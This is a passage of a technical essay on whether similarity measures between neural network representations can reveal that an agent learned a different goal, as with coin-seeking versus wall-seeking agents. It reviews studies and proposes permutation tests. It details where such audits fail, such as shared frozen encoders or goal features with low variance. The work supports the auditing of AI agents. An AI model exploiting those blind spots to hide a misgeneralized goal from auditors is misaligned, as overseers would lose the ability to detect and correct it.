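The HANS result is the most relevant to goal misgeneralization because the models behaved alike in ordinary tests but differently elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The models' accuracy on new MNLI sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

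A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to expose such shortcuts. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On the pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that only swapped the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

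*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models. One used syntax with some success, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The paper also cites evidence that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, or different regions of weight space where training settled. HANS accuracy therefore varies partly because the models learned different methods.

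Ding and colleagues computed all their distances from activations on ordinary MNLI sentences. The positive correlations mean that activations on familiar inputs contained some information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones, as an auditor would hope. This differs from the case of agents A and B, which are indistinguishable on levels where the coin and the wall always coincide, because MNLI does not confound the shortcut with the correct answer so completely. McCoy and colleagues found MNLI examples with heavily overlapping words where the shortcut fails, and these were among those that all 100 models got wrong.

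A correlation of 0.57 is also modest. The order of the PWCCA distances accounts for about 32% of the variation in the order of accuracy differences, and the order of the CKA distances accounts for about 21%. The researchers measured all distances from the model that did best on HANS, so someone without the HANS results would not know which model to use as the reference. The distances also don't show whether the shortcut models had learned a different objective or a poor strategy for the intended one.

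### Harder cases and a newer measure

Ding and colleagues' last benchmark used 100 smaller BERT models, trained with every combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. The models again differed in how they handled unfamiliar sentences, this time with antonyms or numbers, but no measure predicted those differences well. Results were no better for 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corrupted photograph, where the average correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. One possible reason is that accuracy varied less than on HANS. Another is that the pretraining seed changes the representations in many ways unrelated to the test. The second explanation would be a problem for comparing independently trained agents, which usually share no pretraining.

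In 2026, *From Layers to Networks* improved on these results with AD-CKA, a measure that compares several layers at once. It converts each layer's similarity table into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, where steps between more similar inputs are more likely. Multiplying the tables for successive layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. This reduces the influence of similarities that appear in only one layer. CKA then compares the two networks' combined tables.

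AD-CKA had the highest correlations on both tests, but the paper's results table appears to swap the headings for two rank correlations, Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ. On the antonym test, the table lists AD-CKA's τ as 0.41 and its ρ as 0.29, although τ is usually smaller than ρ. For Procrustes distance it lists τ as 0.24 and ρ as 0.18, whereas Ding and colleagues reported 0.178 for τ and 0.243 for ρ. If the headings are swapped, the best ρ rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers, which is a clear improvement but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

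The researcher also has to choose which layers to combine. In other tests in the same paper, layers from throughout a language model worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting differences in individual answers. Testing on known cases can show which choice works. An auditor who has none would have to guess, and trying several choices on the suspect agent would make it more likely that a difference appears by chance.

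### Which measure to use

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on groups of models that differed by design. In the test most like CoinRun, they added an artificial cue for the correct label to the training data. The cue was always reliable for one group of five models, random for another, and partly reliable for the rest. They then compared the models on inputs with random cues, which separates reliance on the cue from reliance on the real content. A measure scored 1 if it rated every pair of models from the same group as more similar than every pair from different groups. CKA scored 1.00 for the image classifier ResNet18 but 0.38 for the language model BERT, where no measure exceeded 0.64.

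No measure did well on everything. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Klabunde and colleagues caution that they could not fully control what each model learned, so some models may not have belonged in their assigned group.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared measures by their agreement with behaviour. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 image models, recorded its answers on 20 datasets, and checked whether models with similar representations also gave similar answers and made similar mistakes. The average correlation between representational and behavioural similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear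 regression and 0.22 for CCA. Procrustes distance also separated trained from untrained models best. The gap between within-group and between-group scores was 3.73 times their spread, compared with 0.57 for CCA.

These results favour Procrustes distance and CKA for finding large differences between models. They are less helpful for finding different goals behind similar behaviour, since a measure that matched behaviour perfectly would score two agents as identical until their behaviour diverged. Bo and colleagues note that they did not fully explore small differences, such as those between seeds. On the HANS models, which differ only in seed, PWCCA had the highest correlation, even though it is in the same family as the measure that agreed least with behaviour in these results. Procrustes distance is a sensible default because it was near the top in both studies, but it still needs testing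 on agents like those being audited.

### Shared data and shared task

Two agents can be similar because they trained on the same data or because they trained on the same task. To vary the task alone, Li and colleagues generated images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, and changed only the labels. With no overlap between tasks, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each learned two attributes, one of them shared, and with full overlap both learned shape, digit and colour. Across these three levels, the trend line for CKA rose from about 0.01 to 0.33 to 0.65. Identical images were therefore not enough to make the networks' final representations similar, and even networks with identical images and labels reached only about 0.65.

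The number of classes is a confound, because the networks had 8 or 10 classes to learn at the lowest level and 800 at the highest. A network that has to distinguish 800 combinations can discard less of the image, which could by itself raise similarity. Li and colleagues also used mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated, to estimate how strongly each kind of overlap was related to similarity. The estimate was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared task and 0.747 when both increased together. The figure for task comes from one architecture and one dataset, while the other two average over several, so the ranking of task above data is tentative.

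The effect of the task also depends on the layer. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the same computer-generated images to report an object's distance, position, rotation or category, with several seeds for each target. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets were often at least as similar as networks with the same target and different seeds. Networks with different targets diverged only in the late layers. This seems to be partly because a network trained on highly varied images learns to represent some of the variation even when it isn't part of the target. An agent trained to reach the wall could similarly represent the coin, so the middle layers of a coin agent and a wall agent might match as closely as those of two coin agents with different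 seeds.

All of these networks had different training objectives, and researchers chose the images. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate the effects of data and task, because an agent's goal affects where it goes and therefore what it sees. An agent that seeks coins will see more of the places where coins appear. A difference between coin agents and wall agents could come from this experience even if their goals had no other effect on the representations. Researchers can check by training another group with the coin reward on experience that resembles the wall agents'. If that group's representations resemble those of the wall agents, the difference is due to data.

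### A test for differences between objectives

The following procedure tests whether a measure can distinguish two known objectives. The researcher trains several agents to get the coin and the same number to reach the wall, using the same architecture and levels and an independent seed for each agent. The levels must place the coin and the wall independently, since otherwise the two rewards could produce identical agents. The researcher then checks from behaviour that each agent learned its intended goal, records a fixed set of states and computes the similarity of every pair of agents on those states. The test statistic is

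$$T = \bar{s}_{\rm within} - \bar{s}_{\rm between},$$

the average similarity of pairs with the same objective minus that of pairs with different objectives. With m agents per group, there are m(m − 1) pairs of the first kind and m² of the second.

To see whether T could be due to chance, the researcher reassigns the "coin" and "wall" labels among the agents in every possible way, keeping the groups the same size, and recomputes T each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, for which T is at least as large as the observed value. Exchanging the two labels everywhere leaves T unchanged, so the number of distinct assignments is half the number of ways to choose m agents from 2m. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

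$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2m}{m}}.$$

In a permutation test that compares two equal groups of agents and ignores which group is which, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10 with three agents per group, 1/35 with four, 1/126 with five and 1/462 with six. With three agents per group, the p-value therefore can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, even if the measure separates the groups perfectly.

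Shuffling the pairs instead can make the p-value too small, because each agent appears in five pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. Six agents make 15 pairs, six within groups and nine between them, so there are 5,005 ways to assign those labels to the pairs. Suppose the goal has no effect on the representations, but three of the six agents happen to use one strategy and three use another, as with the two ways of adding on a clock face. The strategies will line up with the objectives by chance one time in ten. When they do, shuffling agents correctly gives p = 1/10, while shuffling pairs could give 1/5,005. Ding and colleagues faced a similar problem and did not compute confidence intervals for benchmarks in which the models had correlated randomness.

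Agents fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model are not independent either. If each objective has its own pretrained models, all agents fine-tuned from one model should share a label during shuffling, so twelve agents, four from each of three models, count as three. It is better to fine-tune every pretrained model once for each objective and swap labels only between agents from the same model. Six pretrained models then allow 32 distinct label assignments.

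The results should also report the within-group averages separately, because the p-value can be small even when only one group is consistent. If three coin agents matched closely and three wall agents resembled neither the coin agents nor each other, T would be highest for the real group labels. The p-value would be 1/10, the smallest possible, but this would show only that the coin reward produces more consistent agents. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) used an early version of this design with five networks trained on correct labels and five trained on random ones. Only the networks trained on correct labels converged to similar outputs on test images. A gap can also narrow without any increase in agreement. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, the gap between agreement and its estimated ceiling narrowed by 0.057 as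 the researchers trained harder for similarity, but agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135 and the ceiling fell further.

When testing several layers, the researcher can take the largest T across layers for each assignment of labels and compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the other assignments. A small p-value means that something associated with the labels affected the representations, but this could be a difference in software version or training time between the groups. Mixing the order of the training runs helps prevent such differences.

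An auditor usually has only one suspect agent. Given r reference agents known to share the intended goal, the auditor can compute the average similarity of each of the r + 1 agents to the others and see where the suspect ranks. If the suspect ranks lowest, the p-value is 1/(r + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes 19 reference agents. This is feasible for small game agents but rarely for large language models, where a set of harmless fine-tuning runs from the same starting model is a more practical baseline.

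## What a high or low score allows one to conclude

Two agents with opposite goals can get a high score, and two agents that compute exactly the same thing can get a low one. This can happen even when an auditor has plenty of inputs that separate the candidate goals, no outliers that distort CKA, and a good estimate of how much agents with the same goal differ.

### Identical activations, opposite goals

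A researcher could give two agents the same encoder, the early layers that turn a screen into a list of numbers, and freeze it so that training changes only the later layers. If the researcher then rewards one agent for reaching the coin and penalises the other for reaching it, one learns to seek the coin and the other learns to avoid it. The encoder still gives both agents the same activations on any common set of screens, so RSA, CCA and CKA are exactly 1 in every shared layer and Procrustes distance is 0.

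Researchers do train agents this way. The agents in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) learn to play Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders with three convolutional layers that keep their random starting weights. These layers produce 3,136 numbers per screen, and training changes only two dense layers of 64 units and the output branches. Fine-tuning only the last layers of a large pretrained model creates a similar situation.

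Comparing the trained layers as well would often help, since opposite rewards usually change them differently, but it might not. Suppose agent A chooses between states using a single output that weights its coin, wall and layout units by 1, 0 and 0, while a copy of A uses the weights −1, 0 and 0. The copy avoids the states that A prefers, but their hidden activations are identical. Their outputs also have a CKA of 1, because changing the sign of every value is a reflection, which does not affect RSA, CCA, CKA or Procrustes distance. These measures would also fail to distinguish the outputs of two perfect critics for the same policy, one for a reward R and the other for −R. Outputs have fixed meanings, so a researcher should compare them directly, without first allowing a rotation or reflection.

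The goal can therefore lie in how later layers read a representation, much as neural circuits with the same activity can work by different mechanisms. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show what the measures capture instead. They take a target z, which is a list with one number per input, and find the weights w\* and v\* with which linear readouts of X and Y best match it, subject to a penalty. The inner product of the two readouts measures how well they agree. If the target's values are random, with unit variance and no correlation between inputs, the average agreement is

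$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = \operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Y),$$

where K_X and K_Y are similarity tables whose scaling depends on the penalty. After normalisation, a penalty on the size of the weights gives linear CKA, and a penalty on the size of the readout gives the average squared correlation from CCA.

CKA averages over everything that a later layer could read out linearly, and its formula doesn't include the target that an agent actually reads out. For agents A and B, almost all of the agreement that CKA measures comes from readouts of the layout. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a researcher with a specific hypothesis could fix the target z, for example to the position of the coin, instead of averaging. This removes the influence of the layout, but agents with the same frozen encoder would still match perfectly.

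### What similar representations do guarantee

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that similar representations support the same functions, which may seem to contradict the frozen-encoder example. They define two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X as representationally similar when neither holds information about X that the other lacks, meaning that the conditional mutual informations I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) and I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) are both zero. They define functional similarity the same way, with a task Y in place of X. If the input determines the task's answer, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer.

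Two agents can represent their input differently and still both do the same task, because the task may need only part of that input. For example, one agent might represent the colour of the sky and another might not, and both could still locate the coin.

In practice, a later layer can't extract every kind of information. Usable information is only what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can recover. Almudévar and Ortega show that the implication still holds for usable information, provided that composing two transformations in the family gives another member of it. The choice of family matters, because representations that differ for a family of rotations may be equivalent for a family of arbitrary linear maps.

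The experiments tested the theory on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. Representational similarity was measured by how well a transformation of each layer could reconstruct the other. Functional similarity was measured by model stitching, which feeds transformed activations from one network into the remaining layers of another and checks how much of the second network's accuracy remains. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs of layers kept that much accuracy despite low representational similarity. The experiments did not include transformers or reinforcement learning agents.

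This is consistent with the frozen-encoder example, because "functional" here refers to what an ideal head could extract from a representation. A head is the set of layers that turns the representation into an answer. Almudévar and Ortega state that two particular heads need not give the same predictions. A coin-seeking head would work equally well on either agent's encoder, and so would a coin-avoiding head. The theorem guarantees that the same information is available to both agents, but their heads differ because they were trained with different rewards.

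The guarantee also requires exact equivalence. After Agent A loses both its coin and wall units, it still has a CKA of 0.94 with its original version, although no head could then find either object. Successful stitching is also weak evidence of shared goals. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), models with very different biases could be stitched together, and even clustered random noise could be stitched into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to the standard method's failure to check which changes to the input each model ignores. An agent that tracks the coin and one that tracks the wall would pass a stitching test on levels where the coin and wall always coincide.

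### The same function with different representations

Researchers sometimes infer different objectives from a low score. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) compares a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, with a variational autoencoder. CKA between the two networks was generally high in the early layers but low in the last two, and the paper attributes this to their different learning objectives. Their training objectives did differ, but the autoencoder's last two layers, which output means and variances, also differed from its own earlier layers. The low score may therefore partly reflect the unusual format of those layers.

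Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly when a low score can be trusted in a simple case. They study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity,

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x,$$

whose hidden activations are W₁x. Many pairs of weight matrices give the lowest possible training error, and the paper divides them into four nested or overlapping types according to what else they minimise.

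| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity table of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any table is possible |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost any table is possible |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | The training data determine it |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ and W₂ | The training data determine it |

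The first two types allow considerable freedom. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

A small calculation shows why minimising the weights removes this freedom. Suppose an output must equal k times the coin factor, with k positive. The hidden layer can represent the coin with any strength a, as long as the output weight is k/a. The sum of the squared weights is then

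$$a^2 + \frac{k^2}{a^2},$$

which is smallest when a² = k. The strength of the coin signal now reveals how much the output depends on the coin. If agent A were a minimum weight-norm network with a separate output for each factor, its strengths of 3, 1 and 5 would mean that its outputs multiply the coin, wall and layout by 9, 1 and 25. Agent B's outputs would multiply them by 1, 9 and 25, so the two agents would compute different functions. If A and B were only general linear solutions, they could compute the same function, and their CKA of 0.91 would be an accident of how each splits the work between its layers.

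Braun and colleagues tested the effect on RSA by moving networks at random among the weights that solve their task and comparing their similarity tables as they moved. Comparisons that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. Comparisons among minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function still did not match perfectly, because the two types have different tables. Linear regression from one network to another was no more reliable, since its accuracy depended mainly on the types of solution and only slightly on whether the functions matched.

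The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 digits together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

#### Which solutions training finds

A low score between two agents is more informative if training tends to produce one of the minimum-norm types. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights favours minimum representation-norm solutions, because only they minimise the error that this noise causes. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't favour any of the minimum-norm types, because every least-squares solution is already as robust to it as possible.

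Good performance on new data does not favour the minimum-norm types either. A two-layer linear network can adapt to a second dataset by changing only its response to input directions that never varied in training. Its hidden activations on the training inputs then stay exactly the same, so they contain no information about how well it does on the second dataset. This matters for goal misgeneralization because the difference between the positions of the coin and the wall in CoinRun is a direction of this kind.

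These results describe which networks are possible, and gradient descent does not choose among them at random. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied linear networks placed between fixed matrices that stand in for surrounding layers. Almost all the solutions with minimal loss have unaligned representations. However, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, behaves approximately as if it minimised

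$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is the learning rate. The second term favours solutions with small gradients. In the limit of a small learning rate, Ziyin and Chuang prove that any two networks that minimise this quantity have the same similarity table, up to scale, in every pair of layers. This holds even if the networks have different depths and widths and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

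The proof requires linear trainable layers and prediction errors that don't depend on the input. In ordinary networks, the layers do not all match. CKA identified corresponding layers in the image classifiers of Kornblith and colleagues, which would have been impossible if all the layers matched, and pairs of CIFAR-100 classifiers trained on the same data scored only 0.57. Training does make networks' representations similar to some extent, and comparing seeds is the practical way to measure how similar they become for a particular kind of agent.

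### Nearly equal outputs

Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label or token y from an embedding f(x), the last hidden activations, and a vector g(y) for each possible answer:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\left(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\left(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\right)}.$$

If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, so every CCA correlation is 1. This result requires both the embeddings and the differences between answer vectors to span the whole representation space, which is possible only with more answers than dimensions. Language models usually have enough answers. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. An Atari agent with 64 units before its output and at most 18 actions does not have enough, so two such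 agents can assign identical action probabilities even if no invertible linear transformation maps one's representation to the other's.

Two models can give nearly equal probabilities without having nearly equivalent embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for probabilities that are close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In their construction, one model's embeddings of inputs with the same most likely label form a cluster near that label's vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, with the label vectors moved to match. Both models choose the same label for every input, but they disagree about which labels come second and third.

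Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident in their top label, so their disagreement about the other labels contributes less to the KL divergence. The embeddings don't change. As the length rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation never exceeded 0.001.

A similar reordering occurred in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two embedding dimensions. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average CCA correlation was 0.55. This example shows that models can perform about equally well with different representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was over 1.1, more than at the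 start of the simulation.

Closeness does imply similar embeddings under a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities, where a difference between two very unlikely answers still counts. In the 2025 paper, this distance measures how much suitably scaled log-probability differences vary across inputs and labels. The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler condition in terms of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' centred logits, then

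$$d_{\rm logit}^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{mean CCA} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{d_{\rm logit}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here m is the number of embedding dimensions, and μ_m is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the squared distance between the logits is small compared with m times that variance. If the logits barely vary along one of these directions, the guarantee may be vacuous even for models with very similar outputs.

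A small KL divergence can guarantee a small logit distance only if no probability falls below some threshold τ, which must be less than 1/3. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million and the guarantee has no practical value.

The difference also appears when a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In experiments by Nielsen and colleagues on an artificial dataset, all students classified 99.9% of inputs correctly. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the KL divergence had an average CCA correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, compared with 0.999 for students trained to match its logits. For images of birds, the teacher's embeddings linearly encoded attributes such as crest colour, but linear classifiers recovered them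 from the embeddings of KL-trained students only slightly more often than the 3% expected by guessing.

An auditor could easily mistake such a student's low score for evidence of a different goal. But disagreement about unlikely answers is not always harmless. An action with a one-in-a-million probability in tests may become likely elsewhere, so it is worth checking whether the suspect and reference rank their unlikely actions differently.

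### Simple features dominate the score

In the minimum weight-norm network, a feature's strength reflects how much the outputs depend on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that this relation does not hold in nonlinear networks. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, computed linearly from the last hidden layer.

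In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network got both an easy feature and a hard feature right on all held-out inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only around 5%.

The order of learning accounts for part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in various ways, which spreads the feature's variance over several intermediate patterns. When the researchers also counted every pattern of the hard feature's four inputs, in addition to training it first, the gap disappeared. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although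 the network learned both perfectly.

Both features had a causal role. Adding or subtracting the direction that encoded one feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature without affecting the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its two values were closer together.

These differences in variance have a large effect on similarity scores. Suppose a network's easy and hard features have variances of 50 and 5, each lies along a single direction, and nothing else varies. CKA with a network that represents only the easy feature is then

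$$\frac{50\times 50}{\sqrt{50^2+5^2}\times 50}\approx 0.995,$$

while CKA with a network that represents only the hard feature is 0.10. The first network computes both features, but the score makes it look almost identical to one specialist and unrelated to the other.

RSA gave the same pattern in trained networks, with five seeds for each combination of features. Networks that computed both features appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks that computed several hard features resembled networks with only easy features more than other networks trained on the same hard features. In a comparison of coin agents with wall agents, this bias could make average similarity lower within groups than between them. A baseline of agents with the same goal but different seeds would not remove the problem, because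 some of the apparent noise between seeds may be important features that each network represents in its own way.

Changing the measure doesn't solve this. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they used cosine distance for RSA. A measure that ignores variance has the opposite fault, because it gives irrelevant directions as much weight as useful ones. In the network with two outputs, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on behaviour.

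The bias sometimes favours a more complex feature. In one task, image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, eventually favoured the hard feature slightly. An auditor therefore can't correct a score by assuming that complex features are always under-represented by the same amount.

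An agent's goal may depend on a feature that takes up little of its representation. In a platform game, the direction of travel affects every screen, while a coin may be visible only occasionally. Two agents that represent their direction of travel strongly could have a high score even if only one pursues the coin.

Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data and produce a result that is correct once decrypted. The intermediate states contain the relevant information, but not in a simple format that a standard analysis would recognise. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks usually contain features that are easy to read. Still, the example shows that a computation need not leave a recognisable pattern in the activations.

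### What has to be assumed

Whether a score s is evidence about objectives depends on how much more often it occurs when the objectives differ:

$$\frac{P(\text{different}\mid s)}{P(\text{same}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid\text{different})}{P(s\mid\text{same})}\times\frac{P(\text{different})}{P(\text{same})}.$$

Suppose a score below some threshold occurs for 5% of pairs with the same goal and 50% of pairs with different goals. Such a score multiplies the odds of different goals by 10, so an auditor who initially considered a difference 1% likely should now consider it about 9% likely. The auditor can estimate the 5% from runs that have the same goal but different seeds, but has to estimate the 50% from agents known to pursue different goals. Applying that estimate to a suspect agent assumes that a difference in its goal would affect its representation about as much.

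If the agents share a frozen encoder, the score is the same whatever their goals are, so the multiplier is exactly 1. An auditor who treats a high score as evidence of a shared goal must therefore assume that different goals would have changed the compared layers. This assumption is more plausible when training has changed the whole network than when it has changed only the head. Treating a low score as evidence of different goals requires assuming that agents with the same goal develop similar representations. A high and stable score across seeds supports this assumption, but only for agents with the same architecture and training recipe.

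The relevant feature must also be prominent enough to affect the score. There is some reason to expect a feature's prominence to be connected to the goal an agent learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy, more prominent one. By analogy, an agent whose early layers represent the wall much more strongly than the coin may be more likely to learn to pursue the wall when both predict reward. The score would then indicate which goal training was likely to produce, but the auditor would still have to check which one the agent learned.

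Finally, the multiplier applies only to the kinds of goals used to estimate it. Even if coin agents and wall agents have clearly different representations, one cannot infer from this how often the same measure would detect an agent that had learned to avoid enemies.

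## What neuroscience found in animals that perform equally well

Brain recordings can test whether internal activity reveals a difference that nobody has noticed in behaviour. Neuroscientists have traditionally looked for features that all their animals share, and have seldom reported individual differences. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) instead compared two monkeys that were equally accurate at a task. They found that the animals encoded the task differently, and only then discovered a matching difference in behaviour.

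### Two monkeys and one task

In each trial, one of four cues appeared on a screen for half a second. A vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square meant "stay", so the monkey had to choose the same target, left or right, as in the previous trial. A horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square meant "shift", so it had to choose the other target. After a short delay, the monkey moved its eyes to a target and received a drop of liquid if the choice was correct. Each rule had one rectangle and one square, so the monkey could not tell which rule applied from whether the cue was a rectangle or a square. The two monkeys' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.93).

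Fascianelli and colleagues used recordings of 205 neurons from Monkey 1 and 188 from Monkey 2, all in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The neurons were not all recorded at the same time, so the researchers built artificial trials by combining spike counts from different trials of the same kind.

Four cues and two possible previous choices make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. Four of these splits correspond to variables with obvious names: the cue's shape, the rule, the previous choice and the current choice. For every split, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a trial's group from the neural activity. They trained separate classifiers for each monkey, so they never had to pair one animal's neurons with the other's.

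### Cross-condition generalisation

A classifier may be able to read the rule from neural activity even if the brain has no general signal for "stay". Suppose four neurons each respond to a different one of the four cues. A classifier trained on all the cues can identify the rule perfectly by adding the responses of the "vertical rectangle" and "yellow square" neurons and subtracting those of the other two. But a classifier trained only on the rectangles learns to rely on the two rectangle neurons, which don't respond to squares, so it performs at chance on squares. If the brain instead had a neuron that fired for both "stay" cues and neither "shift" cue, a classifier trained on rectangles would work on squares too.

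This is the idea behind cross-condition generalisation, a test that Fascianelli and colleagues took from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). For each of the 35 splits, they trained a classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two. The score is the average accuracy over all 16 ways to choose the held-out pair. To find the chance range, they shuffled the neurons' identities separately within each condition. This destroys any signal that the conditions share but leaves each variable decodable by an ordinary classifier.

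The monkeys differed most between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the cue appeared. In Monkey 1, shape had the highest generalisation score. An ordinary classifier could also decode the rule, but the rule did not generalise across conditions until after the cue had disappeared. In Monkey 2, the rule had the highest score, and an ordinary linear classifier could not decode shape. The current choice generalised in both animals, and the previous choice generalised in neither.

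Monkey 2's neurons still carried information about shape. When the researchers reduced the noise and compared conditions two at a time, they could decode shape in both animals. The animals therefore differed in how their neurons encoded shape, and a test for whether the information was present could have missed this difference.

Fascianelli and colleagues suggest that Monkey 1 had a more "visual" strategy, perhaps a memorised table of what to do for each cue, while Monkey 2 grouped the cues by their meaning. Monkey 1's recordings covered an additional area below a groove in the cortex, but restricting the analysis to the area both animals shared gave comparable decoding results, so electrode placement seems unlikely to explain the difference. "Shape" is a simplification, because the rectangles were grey and the squares coloured, so Monkey 1's neurons may have been distinguishing grey from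 colour.

### The difference in reaction times

The neural results led the researchers to reanalyse behaviour, grouping trials by shape and by rule. Neither variable significantly affected either monkey's accuracy, but reaction times followed the neural pattern. Monkey 2's varied with the rule (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but not with shape (p = 0.28). Monkey 1's varied with shape, and the effect of the rule was borderline (p = 0.05). The evidence is weaker for Monkey 1, partly because the paper gives two p-values for its shape effect, 0.002 in the text and 0.02 in a figure legend.

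The effects were also small. A regression on shape, rule, previous choice and their combinations explained 12% of the variance in Monkey 1's reaction times and 18% in Monkey 2's. In both animals the strongest predictor was the combination of previous choice and rule, which determines the correct answer. Shape had more weight for Monkey 1 and the rule had more for Monkey 2, each with a p-value of 10⁻³⁴. This p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the regression 100 times per monkey on random subsets of the same trials and then compared the two sets of fits. With 100 fits per monkey, 10⁻³⁴ is about the lowest p-value the test can give, and it shows only that the two sets did not overlap.

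More fits could not make up for having only two animals. If each monkey's reaction times were equally likely to follow shape or rule, regardless of what its neurons encoded, the reaction times would match the neural pattern in both monkeys by chance one time in four.

### Eighty networks with the same accuracy

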